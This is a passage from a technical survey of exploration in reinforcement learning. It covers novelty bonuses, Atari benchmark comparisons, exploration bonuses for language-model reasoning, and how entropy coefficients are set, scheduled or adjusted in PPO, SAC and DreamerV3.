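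RND handles the button better, because the target network always gives the same output for the same picture and both pictures soon become familiar. It still fails when the noise keeps producing new pictures. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) shows this in a small maze. The agent sees only the 5 × 5 pixels around it and earns 1 point for every time step it spends at a goal near the top. Dots appear at random positions in the bottom corridor at the start of each attempt, and the new arrangements generate RND bonus throughout training. Over five random seeds, the agent with the bonus did worse on average than one trained on the task reward alone.

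A predictor that adapts slowly can also make a bonus useless. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested an early prediction-error bonus on 14 Atari games, where it led to significantly faster learning than epsilon-greedy. The bonus helped in a game that requires the player to resurface. The model predicted the effects of resurfacing badly, so the agent received a high bonus for it and eventually learned to do it at the right time. But when a game changed dramatically, the predictor could not adapt quickly, and almost every state received nearly the same bonus, which gave the agent no direction.

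The bonus can also fade before the agent finds any reward, because the predictor's error shrinks as it improves. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) names this as one of two serious drawbacks of RND, along with its dependence on how the random network is initialised. In the extreme case, the original RND paper notes, a sufficiently powerful training algorithm could find a predictor that copies the target on every input. The bonus would then be zero even in places the agent has never visited. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's output from a normal distribution, which allows a statistical analysis of how the bonus converges. That analysis treats different states as independent, but in practice similar states may have similar distributions because they share a neural network.

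A heavily weighted novelty bonus can distract the agent from its task, even when it measures novelty accurately. Chen and colleagues point out that the policy that maximises task reward plus bonus may not maximise task reward alone. At the start of training every state is new, so an agent can collect plenty of bonus by exploring an empty corridor while an easy task reward lies in the other direction. Lowering the weight reduces this distraction but weakens exploration in the tasks that need it.

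### The comparison on Atari games

Much of the early evidence for bonuses came from one Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must complete long sequences of moves before scoring. Studies used different learning algorithms and amounts of training. For example, the RND agent was trained on 1.97 billion frames, compared with 100 million for the first pseudo-count agent.

Ali Taïga and colleagues put all the methods on an equal footing. They combined each bonus with the same learning agent, Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN, and trained it for 200 million frames per game. They tested two density models for pseudo-counts, called CTS and PixelCNN, along with ICM and RND. Epsilon fell from 1 to 0.01 over the first million frames both in the baseline and in the runs with a bonus, so the comparison measures what the bonus adds. They tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge* and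 then used the same settings on every game. These are the final scores on the seven games that an earlier classification lists as hardest to explore:

| Game | Epsilon-greedy only | CTS | PixelCNN | ICM | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 | 5,199 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 | 1,246 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 | 19,422 |
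| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,556 | 1,555 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,470 | 1,684 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −6.5 | −11.4 | −35.9 | −1.8 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 |

All four bonuses helped greatly on the game used for tuning. On the other six games, none was clearly better than epsilon-greedy, and on *Gravitar* all four were worse.

The full set of 60 games includes many where exploration is easy. A count of the final scores puts RND above epsilon-greedy on 25 games and below it on 34, and CTS above it on 18 and below it on 41. Many of the differences are small, but some are large. RND scored 2,675 on *Chopper Command*, against 12,578 for epsilon-greedy, and CTS scored 0 on *Elevator Action*, against 75,946. But CTS did better than epsilon-greedy on *Seaquest*, with 27,028 against 16,045. NoisyNets, which adds learned noise to the network's weights and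 uses no bonus, beat epsilon-greedy on 44 of the 60 games.

Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned CTS and RND again on five other games, in case these results came from tuning on a single unusual game. Scores rose on those five, but the overall conclusion did not change. The best β for CTS fell from 0.0005 to 0.0001, and for RND it stayed at 0.00005. For PixelCNN, the best value on *Montezuma's Revenge* was 0.1, 200 times the value for CTS, although both methods use the same bonus formula. A good β for one way of estimating novelty is therefore little help in choosing β for another.

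Longer training did not help much either. When the researchers extended runs to a billion frames, scores on most of the hard games levelled off or fell, and on *Montezuma's Revenge* only RND benefited. They suggest that the bonus may collapse after a while, leaving the agent with too few random actions to make up for it. They concede that tuning for the longer runs would probably have improved the results.

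The study tests the bonuses without the other techniques used with them in the original papers. An earlier version, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), reports that some of those techniques were critical to RND's published performance. Rainbow may also make a bonus less necessary, because it replays important experiences more often and so learns more from a rare success. The results are therefore only weak evidence against bonuses in general, though they are strong evidence against tuning a bonus on one task and expecting it to help on others.

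### Choosing the weight during training

DeepMind's *Agent57* (2020) trains a family of policies, each with its own bonus weight and discount factor, ranging from purely task-driven to strongly exploratory. At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm picks which policy will play. It applies an upper-confidence rule to each policy's task scores from recent episodes only, so its choices can change as training proceeds. If exploratory policies score badly in an easy game, the bandit soon stops choosing them.

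Agent57 outperformed the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari set, but it needed a lot of training. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) gives its score on *Alien* as about 3,100 after a billion frames and 253,000 after 90 billion. A later agent, MEME, reached about 41,000 on the same game in 200 million frames. The engineer still chooses the members of the family, the number of recent games that the bandit uses, and the bandit's own exploration settings. If no member of the family suits a task, the bandit still has to choose from among them.

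Chen and colleagues, who designed the maze with the random dots, adjust a single weight continuously. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), starts from a constraint: the policy that maximises task reward plus bonus should earn as much task reward as the best policy trained on task reward alone. Nobody knows how much that best policy would earn, so EIPO trains a task-only policy alongside the mixed one and uses it as the standard of comparison. The mixed policy maximises

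(1 + k) × task reward + bonus,

where k is a multiplier that changes during training. If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, k rises and the bonus counts for less. If it earns more, exploration is paying off, and k falls. In the maze, k fell until the agent began to find the goal, between 0.5 and 1 million frames, and later rose.

They tested EIPO with the RND bonus on 61 Atari games, with at least five seeds per game. They measured the probability that one method outscores another, averaged over games, so 0.5 means no difference. Ordinary RND scored 0.49 against an agent trained only on task reward (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), which agrees with the comparison by Ali Taïga and colleagues. EIPO scored 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67).

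EIPO also scored 0.59 against a version of RND whose bonus weight fell on a preset linear schedule. In most games k rose over time, which is consistent with a schedule that reduces exploration. In some it fell, and on *Carnival* a late fall in k coincided with a jump in the score. A schedule that always reduces the bonus would have done the opposite. The evidence is weaker for games that are hard to explore, where EIPO's mean score was only slightly above that of RND with normalised task rewards and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

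EIPO's initial k and the speed at which k changes must still be set in advance. The same values worked across the 61 games, but Chen and colleagues found less consistent gains when they kept those values and replaced RND with ICM. Either ICM is a worse bonus or the right values depend on the bonus, and their preliminary test cannot distinguish these explanations. EIPO can reduce the weight of a misleading bonus, but it does not improve the bonus's measure of novelty.

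### Bonuses for language models

A language model can write so many different texts that the same chain of reasoning almost never occurs twice. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried to group similar responses. They converted each response into a list of numbers, used those numbers to assign it to a cell, and counted visits to each cell. Most responses fell into the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts could not be used to tell one line of reasoning from another.

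In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) count final answers instead. On mathematics problems, their models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even over many attempts. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the rewards equal the average and the question contributes nothing to the update.

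Song and colleagues found that training on solved questions also reduced the variety of the model's answers to unsolved ones, even though one would expect the model to keep its original variety on those. Over a long run, the model in training solved fewer of the training questions than the original model did with the same number of attempts.

Song and colleagues' first remedy adds a bonus of c/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question and c is a weight. The bonus helped the models solve more training questions but did not reliably improve test results. The upper-confidence rule behind it was designed for noisy rewards, where a bad first result may be bad luck. Automatic checks of mathematical answers have no such noise, so one rejection shows that an answer is wrong. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus harmed generalisation by encouraging the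 model to repeat wrong answers.

Their improved version subtracts a constant from 1/√N before multiplying by c. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a positive bonus the first three times it appears, no bonus the fourth time, and a penalty after that. When every answer in a group is correct, the method switches the bonus off so that it doesn't penalise the model for repeating a correct answer. Another variant ignores history and penalises answers that occur more than once in the current group.

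Over three random seeds and four sets of competition problems, both variants beat plain GRPO on nearly all measures of pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts, for k from 1 to 32. The two variants encourage different kinds of variety. In groups of eight answers to unsolved questions, plain GRPO gave 4.8 different answers on average, the history-based variant 4.9 and the group-based variant 5.4. The history-based variant solved more questions during training, because an answer that is new within one group may already have failed many times.

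This approach requires questions with short answers that a program can compare. Song and colleagues tested it only on single-turn problems. The engineer must also choose the weight and, in the history-based variant, the constant to subtract.

Dai and colleagues use bonuses that don't require counting. One is the average negative log-probability that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote, which is high when those tokens were improbable. A model could earn this bonus by writing improbable nonsense, so they cap it at a fixed fraction of the absolute value of the task reward. If the cap is one third and the bonus has full weight, a correct answer worth 1 can receive at most 1.33 in total, and a wrong answer worth −1 can receive at most −0.67. If wrong answers are worth 0, their cap is also 0, so only correct answers can earn a bonus.

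For models trained with a critic, a network that predicts future reward, Dai and colleagues use several critics that share most of their weights but train on different samples of the data. The bonus grows with the disagreement among the critics' predictions. Dai and colleagues prove that this disagreement approximates a count-based bonus in a simplified setting where rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features.

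The reported gain over standard training is about 3 points on the AIME mathematics benchmarks. Each year's AIME set has 30 problems, so this is about one more problem solved per set. The engineer must still set the method's cap, a scaling factor and the weight of the bonus, and the weight typically decreases on a preset schedule.

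## Entropy terms with a fixed or decaying coefficient

Unlike an exploration bonus, an entropy term rewards spread-out choices regardless of which states the agent reaches. The idea goes back to Williams and Peng's *Function Optimization Using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (1991). It became routine with A3C (2016), in which many copies of an agent learn in parallel, and PPO (2017), which limits how far one update can move the policy. In the simplest versions, the entropy coefficient stays constant or falls on a preset schedule.

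### Entropy bonuses and maximum-entropy learning

Taricco writes the objective as

J = E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ + αH(sₜ))],

where H(sₜ) is the policy's entropy in the state at step t, E denotes the average over runs, and the other symbols have the same meaning as before.

A3C and PPO do not optimise this objective in full. They work with the advantage of an action, which is how much better it did than the policy's average in that state, and they compute it from task rewards alone. The entropy term then adds a correction for the current state only. For an action with probability p(a), the correction is equivalent to adding

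α(−ln p(a) − H)

to its advantage. Under the policy 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, this adds 4.4α to each rare action and subtracts 0.14α from the common one. With α at 0.01, a rare action gets 0.044, which outweighs a small disadvantage but not one of 0.1.

A softmax policy computes its probabilities from a score for each action, and the gradient for an action's score also contains the factor p(a). Because of this factor, an action with a probability of one in a million recovers extremely slowly even though its correction is large, so an entropy bonus is better at slowing a collapse than at undoing one.

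Maximum-entropy learning, by contrast, optimises the whole sum, so entropy in later states counts towards the value of the current action. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is the best-known algorithm of this kind. The same coefficient can produce opposite preferences in the two kinds of algorithm. Suppose an agent must choose between a left door, which gives a reward of 0.9 and leads to a room with four buttons, and a right door, which gives 1.0 and leads to a room with one button. Pressing any button gives no reward and ends the episode. With α at 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent with an entropy bonus takes the left door 27% of the time. A maximum-entropy agent takes it 59% of the time, because the entropy of choosing among four buttons adds 0.137 to the left door's value.

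### The coefficient and the reward scale

With a single choice between two actions, the two kinds of algorithm agree. The agent maximises

p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₂ + αH,

where p is the probability of the better action. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)/α)).

This is the Boltzmann formula, with the entropy coefficient as the temperature. At a coefficient of 0.1:

| Rewards | Probability of the better action | Chance of choosing the other |
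|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.09 | 0.52 | 48% |
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.73 | 27% |
| 10 and 9 | 0.99995 | about 1 in 22,000 |

The rows show the same task with different units of reward. In the top row the agent acts almost at random, and in the bottom row it has practically stopped exploring. The agent's behaviour depends only on the ratio of the reward gap to the coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.1 has no meaning without the reward scale. If all rewards are multiplied by ten, the coefficient must also be multiplied by ten to keep the same behaviour.

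In longer tasks, the relevant gap between actions is a difference in return, which also depends on the discount factor and on how often rewards arrive. An action that brings an extra reward of 0.01 at every step from then on adds 1 to the return if the discount factor is 0.99, but only 0.1 if it is 0.9. Copying a coefficient from a published experiment therefore makes sense only if the rewards, their frequency and the discount factor are similar.

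### DreamerV3's fixed coefficient

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that one preset entropy coefficient can work across many tasks. Its agent, DreamerV3, learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on sequences of events that the model predicts. The entropy coefficient is 0.0003 on every task and throughout training.

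This is possible because Dreamer rescales the returns. In each batch, it takes the difference between the 95th and the 5th percentile of the returns, which leaves out extreme values. It smooths this range over time by keeping 99% of the old estimate and adding 1% of the new one. The policy then learns from

(return − predicted return) / max(1, S),

where S is the smoothed range. If returns are spread over a range of 500, an action that brings 5 more than expected counts as 0.01. On a task with the same structure but rewards a tenth as large, S is 50, the same action brings 0.5 more, and the result is again 0.01.

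The lower limit of 1 matters when rewards are rare. Before the agent has found any reward, the estimated returns differ only because of errors in its predictions. Errors of about ±0.0001 would give a range of 0.0002, and dividing by that range would inflate each error to 0.5, far above the entropy coefficient. With the limit, the errors stay below the coefficient, and the entropy term can keep the policy varied until the agent finds a reward.

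Hafner and colleagues considered several alternatives and found no settings for any of them that were stable across domains. PPO commonly normalises advantages instead of returns, which fixes the relative weight of reward and entropy whether or not any worthwhile reward is within reach. Dividing by the standard deviation fails when rewards are rare and the deviation is close to zero. Rules that hold entropy at a target avoid the scale problem, but Hafner and colleagues report that they explore slowly when rewards are sparse and reach lower final performance when rewards are dense.

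Dreamer was tested on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots, three-dimensional mazes and *Minecraft*, with at least five random seeds per task. It matched or beat the best specialised methods in most comparisons and beat PPO in every domain. In *Minecraft*, where training takes too long for extensive tuning, Dreamer ran with its default settings. All ten Dreamer agents found a diamond within 100 million steps, and none of the other algorithms tested did. Like Dreamer, PPO had a fixed entropy coefficient, which was set to 0.01 after tuning for performance across domains. The two algorithms differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence about the entropy term itself.

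The ablation removed individual techniques on 14 tasks. Return normalisation was among the most important, behind only the techniques that stabilise the world model's training. Each technique was critical on some tasks and made little difference on others. These results support normalising returns, but the ablation did not vary the entropy coefficient, so they don't show how much worse 0.0001 or 0.001 would have been.

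Dreamer's effective entropy coefficient also varies with S, because dividing the returns by S has the same effect on the balance between returns and entropy as multiplying the coefficient by S. In the task's own units, the entropy weight is 0.0003 when S is at most 1 and 0.15 when S is 500. The normaliser is therefore a feedback rule that responds to the size of returns rather than to entropy. When S is below 1, the normaliser does nothing, and the balance again depends on reward scale, as in the two-action example.

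Besides using an entropy term, Dreamer makes discrete actions more random by mixing 99% of the network's probabilities with 1% of a uniform distribution, which amounts to a constant epsilon of 0.01.

Robustness to reward scale also doesn't ensure good exploration. The preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) gives scores by category on BSuite, a set of small diagnostic tasks. Dreamer had the best score for robustness to reward scale, 0.82, compared with 0.73 for DQN and 0.60 for PPO. For exploration, it scored 0.01, while Bootstrapped DQN, which trains several value estimates and follows one at a time, scored 0.68. The difference comes mainly from Deep Sea, where the reward lies at the end of a long sequence of correct moves that step-by-step randomness almost never completes.

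### What entropy does for optimisation

An entropy term can also make the training objective easier to optimise. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed et al., 2019) found that it can smooth the objective, and *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei et al., 2020) proved that softmax policies can converge faster with it.

The two-action problem shows both effects. The rewards are again 1.0 and 0.9, but the policy starts with a probability of only 0.001 on the better action. The updates use exact gradients and a step size of 1. Without an entropy term, the policy takes about 5,060 steps to reach even odds, because the gradient is tiny while one action has nearly all the probability. With a coefficient of 0.1, it takes about 770 steps, because the entropy term makes the gradient larger.

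Near the end of training, the entropy term changes convergence from polynomial to exponential. Without the term, the probability of the worse action falls roughly as 5/t, so each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as long. With the term, the distance to the final policy halves about every 18 steps. However, the regularised problem is easier partly because its solution is less demanding, since the final policy takes the better action only 73% of the time.

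How much the term helps also depends on the algorithm. Natural policy gradient rescales each update according to how much it changes the action probabilities, which removes the plateau. In continuous time without an entropy term, the probability of the worse action falls as exp(−Δt), where Δ is the action gap. With the term, the policy approaches its final form as exp(−αt). The entropy term therefore speeds up convergence only if α exceeds Δ, and the final policy then takes the worse action more than 27% of the time.

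*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that, for any such problem with finitely many states and actions, natural policy gradient converges exponentially without regularisation, at a rate set by the smallest gap between an optimal and a suboptimal action in any state. The analysis uses exact advantages. A real agent has to estimate these from the actions it tries, so the entropy term also helps by providing data for the estimates.

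### How much reward the term costs

A maximum-entropy policy gives up some task reward in exchange for entropy. A standard bound on the loss is

α ln(n) / (1 − γ),

where n is the number of actions. The proof is short. An optimal policy for the task scores at least its full return R* on the regularised objective, because entropy is never negative. The policy that maximises the regularised objective scores at least as much. Entropy can account for at most ln(n) per step, or α ln(n)/(1 − γ) of the discounted total, so the rest must come from the task. Müller and Cayci give the same argument for a KL penalty towards a reference policy.

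With four actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and a coefficient of 0.01, the bound on lost return is 1.39. If the agent can receive a reward of 1 at every step, the best return is 100, so the loss is at most 1.4%. If the task gives a single reward of 1 on completion, the bound is larger than the best possible return and so provides no useful guarantee.

With a coefficient of 0.01, a maximum-entropy agent can lose almost all of the task's return. Suppose one of four actions completes the task for a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while the other three do nothing. By choosing at random among the three useless actions, the agent collects 0.01 × ln 3 per step, a discounted total of about 1.10 over an endless episode, which is more than the reward for finishing. The optimal policy under this objective finishes only about once in 19,000 steps and gives up 99.5% of the task's return. With an entropy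 bonus of the same size, the agent finishes with a probability of 62% at each step. Lowering the coefficient to 0.001 makes even the maximum-entropy agent finish immediately in more than 99.9% of cases.

The linear bound is often far too pessimistic for small coefficients. With a single choice between two actions, the exact loss is Δ/(1 + exp(Δ/α)):

| Coefficient | Linear bound | Loss with a gap of 0.1 | Loss with a gap of 0.01 |
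|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.027 | 0.0048 |
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.012 | 0.0045 |
| 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.00067 | 0.0038 |
| 0.01 | 0.0069 | 0.0000045 | 0.0027 |

With a gap of 0.1, reducing the coefficient tenfold cuts the loss by a factor of about 6,000. With a gap of 0.01, the same reduction doesn't even halve it. Müller and Cayci prove that this exponential pattern holds in general. Their upper bound on the loss is proportional to

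exp(−Δ(1/α − 1)) × (1/α)ᶜ,

where Δ is now the smallest gap in any state. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so no analysis can improve the rate. The result is specific to entropy. For a penalty based on the sum of the logarithms of the action probabilities, they show that the loss falls only in proportion to the coefficient.

Engineers don't know Δ in advance because it depends on the optimal policy, which training is meant to find. The same kind of unknown made epsilon schedules hard to set. One nearly tied choice in a rarely visited state is enough to make Δ small.

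The constant c is the divergence between the optimal policy and the reference policy, divided by 1 − γ. With four actions, one of them optimal in each state, a uniform reference and a discount factor of 0.99, c is about 139. If the smallest gap is 0.1, the exponential factor outweighs the other factor only when the coefficient is below about 0.00008. For larger coefficients, the linear bound is more useful, though the true loss may be much smaller than either bound.

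### Lowering the coefficient

A smaller coefficient α gives a better final policy but slower convergence, so the best fixed value depends on the length of the run. After k steps of size η, regularised natural policy gradient is within about exp(−αηk) of the regularised optimum. If the engineer relies on the linear bound for the bias, a suitable α is ln(k)/(ηk), for which Müller and Cayci report a total error of the same order. For 10,000 steps of size 1, both are about 0.0009.

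The exponential estimate allows a larger coefficient. Ignoring constants, the bias is about exp(−Δ/α), and the two errors balance when α = √(Δ/(ηk)). The total error then falls exponentially in the square root of the number of steps, the rate Müller and Cayci prove. With η = 1, a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, the coefficient is about 0.0032 and the error factor is about exp(−32).

This choice requires knowing the gap. If the engineer assumes a gap of 0.1 but the true gap is 0.01, the bias factor falls only to exp(−3.2), or about 4%. Assuming 0.01 when the true gap is 0.1 gives a coefficient of 0.001 and a bias factor of exp(−10), which is still tiny. As with epsilon schedules, underestimating the gap is safer but slows convergence.

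A decaying coefficient avoids committing to one run length. Müller and Cayci show that natural policy gradient already follows such a schedule implicitly. If it starts from the uniform policy and takes infinitely small steps with exact advantages, its policy at time t is exactly the optimal policy for an entropy coefficient of 1/t. For example, with two actions whose rewards differ by Δ, natural policy gradient gives the better action log-odds of Δt at time t, while the optimal policy for entropy coefficient α gives it log-odds of Δ/α. These are equal when α = 1/t. With exact advantages, this algorithm therefore already does what an explicit 1/t schedule would do.

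The problem is worse when rewards are estimated. In a bandit problem, the policy that maximises estimated reward plus entropy is a Boltzmann policy whose temperature is the entropy coefficient, so the conflict that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found in temperature schedules applies to the coefficient too.

For some problems, theory supplies a schedule. Szpruch and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal scheduling of entropy regulariser for continuous-time linear-quadratic reinforcement learning*, assume fixed-length episodes, quadratic costs, and a state that responds linearly to the agent's control, with unknown coefficients. They prove that, with a suitable entropy schedule, regret over N episodes grows as √N, up to a logarithmic factor.

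A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. In such problems, the entropy term makes the agent add normally distributed noise to its control, with a variance proportional to the coefficient. The noise costs an amount proportional to the coefficient in each episode. If it is also the only source of information, the loss from imperfect estimates is inversely proportional to the sum of all coefficients so far:

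- A constant coefficient makes the cost of the noise grow in proportion to N.
- A coefficient that falls as 1/n, where n is the episode number, makes the noise cheap, but the loss from poor estimates grows almost in proportion to N.
- A coefficient that falls as 1/√n makes both costs grow as √N.

This calculation doesn't involve an action gap, because the agent chooses from a continuous range of controls and a small error causes only a very small loss. The engineer can therefore choose the shape of the schedule without knowing the gap, but has to know that the problem is linear-quadratic, which isn't true of an Atari game or a language model.

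Decay also affects which policy the agent ends up with when several are equally good. If both doors in the earlier example give a reward of 1.0, a maximum-entropy agent chooses the door with four buttons behind it about 80% of the time, whatever the coefficient. This preference remains as the coefficient shrinks to zero. Müller and Cayci prove that the limit is the optimal policy closest to the reference policy over a whole episode.

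Jhaveri and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a different limit by using separate temperatures to compute values and choose actions. If the temperature for values vanishes faster, the difference between the doors disappears and the agent takes each half the time. Their theorems concern which policy the learner approaches as regularisation vanishes, and don't provide a decay rate for a particular task.

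### Robustness and precision

Some researchers keep an entropy term throughout training because they want the final policy to be random. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), Eysenbach and Levine prove that maximum-entropy policies are robust to certain disturbances in the rewards and the environment's dynamics.

For a single choice among n actions, the reward part of the argument is an exact identity. The policy's expected reward plus α times its entropy, minus α ln(n), equals its expected reward in the worst case, when an adversary may change the reward of each action a by an amount d(a) subject to

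average of exp(−d(a)/α) ≤ 1.

The exponential penalises large cuts heavily, so the adversary has to compensate for them by raising other rewards. A policy that concentrates on one action is easier to harm than a spread-out policy, which also benefits from the increases.

In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and a coefficient of 0.1, the adversary's best response to the maximum-entropy policy is to change both rewards to 0.962, so the policy earns 0.962. Against a deterministic policy that always takes the better action, the adversary can cut that action's reward to 0.931. Without an adversary, the deterministic policy earns 1.0 and the maximum-entropy policy earns 0.973. The entropy term therefore reduces earnings by 0.027 in normal conditions and raises the worst case by 0.031.

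The coefficient determines how large a disturbance to the rewards the entropy term protects against. Here, no disturbance in the permitted set lowers any reward by more than α ln 2, or 0.069. A coefficient chosen for exploration may give a level of protection unrelated to the disturbances the agent will meet. The guarantee applies to the policy that maximises the objective, which training may not find.

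Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, examine control problems on which maximum-entropy methods fail but other algorithms succeed. They accept that entropy improves exploration and robustness, but their experiments on a variety of control problems show that it can also steer optimisation away from good solutions when a task requires precise, low-entropy behaviour.

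A fixed entropy coefficient can make the optimal policy favour a route with a lower reward. Suppose two routes each take 20 steps, with four actions available at every step. The first gives a reward of 1.0 at the end but requires exactly the right action each time, and any mistake ends the episode with no reward. The second gives 0.8 whichever actions are taken. With no discounting and a coefficient of 0.01, entropy adds 20 × 0.01 × ln 4 = 0.28 to the second route, for a total of 1.08. The optimal maximum-entropy policy then takes the first route only about once in 2,300 attempts. It favours the first route only if the coefficient is below about 0.007, or below about 0.0007 if both routes take 200 steps.

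These findings are compatible with Eysenbach and Levine's proof. The easy route is safer if something may disturb the agent's actions or rewards, but otherwise it is worse. Whether to choose it depends on which disturbances the finished agent will face and how much they would reduce its reward, and neither can be determined from the proof or the entropy coefficient.

Randomness can even make a policy less reliable. Taricco points to offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded data. A high-entropy policy there puts probability on actions that the data do not cover, and the agent's value estimates for those actions are unreliable. Because the agent collects no new data during training, it cannot correct these errors through experience or benefit from exploration.

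## Rules that adjust the entropy coefficient during training

To fix the entropy coefficient in advance, an engineer has to know how large the rewards are. The alternative is to choose a target entropy and let a feedback rule adjust the coefficient during training. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a maximum-entropy algorithm, has had such a rule since 2018.

### The coefficient as the price of entropy

SAC originally used a fixed coefficient. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, replaced it with one adjusted during training because a poor fixed value could drastically reduce performance. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies the same idea to robot walking, with the further reason that entropy can vary unpredictably between tasks and within one run as the policy improves.

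The rule comes from restating the problem. The agent now maximises task reward alone, but its entropy must be at least H₀. *Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* (2023) writes this requirement separately for each time step, averaged over the states the agent reaches at that step. For a single choice, the standard method for such problems looks for the balance point of

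reward + α(H − H₀),

where the policy makes the expression as large as possible and α, which cannot be negative, makes it as small as possible. For any given α, the term αH₀ is a constant, so the policy faces the familiar objective of reward plus α times entropy. If entropy is below H₀, the bracket is negative and a larger α makes the expression smaller. If entropy is above H₀, a smaller α does. At the balance point, α is the price of entropy: the extra reward the agent could earn for each nat by which the engineer relaxed the requirement.

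SAC approximates this by alternating small updates to the policy with small updates to the coefficient. *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) gives the loss function for the coefficient, and its slope is simply H − H₀. The update is therefore

new α = old α + step size × (H₀ − measured entropy).

Take the two actions with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 again, with a target entropy of 0.5 nats, a step size of 0.1 and a starting coefficient of 0.02. To keep the example simple, let the policy adapt fully after each update:

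| Updates so far | Coefficient | Chance of the better action | Entropy | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 99.3% | 0.040 | 0.460 |
| 1 | 0.066 | 82.0% | 0.472 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.069 | 81.0% | 0.486 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.070 | 80.6% | 0.492 | 0.008 |

The coefficient settles at about 0.072, where the agent takes the better action 80% of the time. Lowering the entropy target by 0.01 nats from there would raise the expected reward by about 0.00072, which is the coefficient times the change in the target. If the rewards were 10 and 9, the coefficient would settle at 0.72 and the agent would still take the better action 80% of the time. The engineer can therefore get the intended amount of randomness without knowing the reward scale.

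This has a drawback when the agent has not yet found any reward. Suppose its value estimates for two useless actions differ by 0.0001 only because of prediction errors. The rule lowers the coefficient to 0.000072, and the agent then takes the action with the higher estimate 80% of the time. This may help explain why Hafner and colleagues found that entropy targets explore slowly when rewards are sparse.

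Haarnoja and colleagues report that the rule largely removes the need to tune SAC for each task. With this rule and several other changes, SAC outperformed earlier methods on simulated benchmarks. They also applied SAC to a real four-legged robot and a robotic hand. The benchmarks compared whole algorithms, so they cannot show how much the rule contributed to these results.

### The customary target

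The usual entropy target is minus the number of action dimensions, so a robot with six motors gets a target of −6. Entropy can be negative because the actions are continuous. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has an entropy of ln w, which is negative when w is less than 1.

SAC typically draws each action from a normal distribution and squashes it into the range from −1 to 1. The highest possible entropy per dimension is then ln 2, or 0.69. The customary target of −1 per dimension corresponds to an even spread over an interval of width 0.37, or to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.09. This is moderate noise around a preferred action, with a standard deviation of less than a twentieth of the full range.

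The flight-control study describes this number as a good empirical value, and no theorem gives it. It depends on the units of the action. If an engineer measured the same motor commands on a scale from −10 to 10, a target of −1 would still allow a standard deviation of 0.09, but that would be ten times smaller relative to the range. The target also restricts only the total entropy across motors. If one of six motors acts completely at random, the other five can bring the total to −6 with standard deviations of about 0.06 each.

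A fixed target also requires as much randomness at the end of training as at the beginning, although the flight-control study itself predicts that the need for exploration will decrease. This does the most harm in tasks that need precise movements. Engineers can reduce the harm by using the mean action after training, but the agent will still have learned its value estimates from noisy behaviour.

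Some engineers override the convention of setting the target entropy to minus the number of action dimensions. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains an underwater robot to follow a pipeline, uses a target of −1.8. It also stops the coefficient from falling below 0.018, so that the entropy term never disappears. If entropy is still above the target at that limit, the rule cannot reduce the coefficient any further to bring it down.

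With discrete actions the convention fails completely. The entropy of a choice among four actions lies between 0 and ln 4, or 1.39, so a target of −4 is always satisfied. Measured entropy exceeds it by at least 4 nats, and the rule keeps lowering the coefficient until the entropy term has no effect. The engineer needs a positive target instead, such as a fraction of the maximum. Suppose one of four actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0:

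| Target as a share of ln 4 | Chance of the best action, and expected reward |
|---|---|
| 98% | about 0.36 |
| 50% | about 0.81 |
| 10% | about 0.98 |

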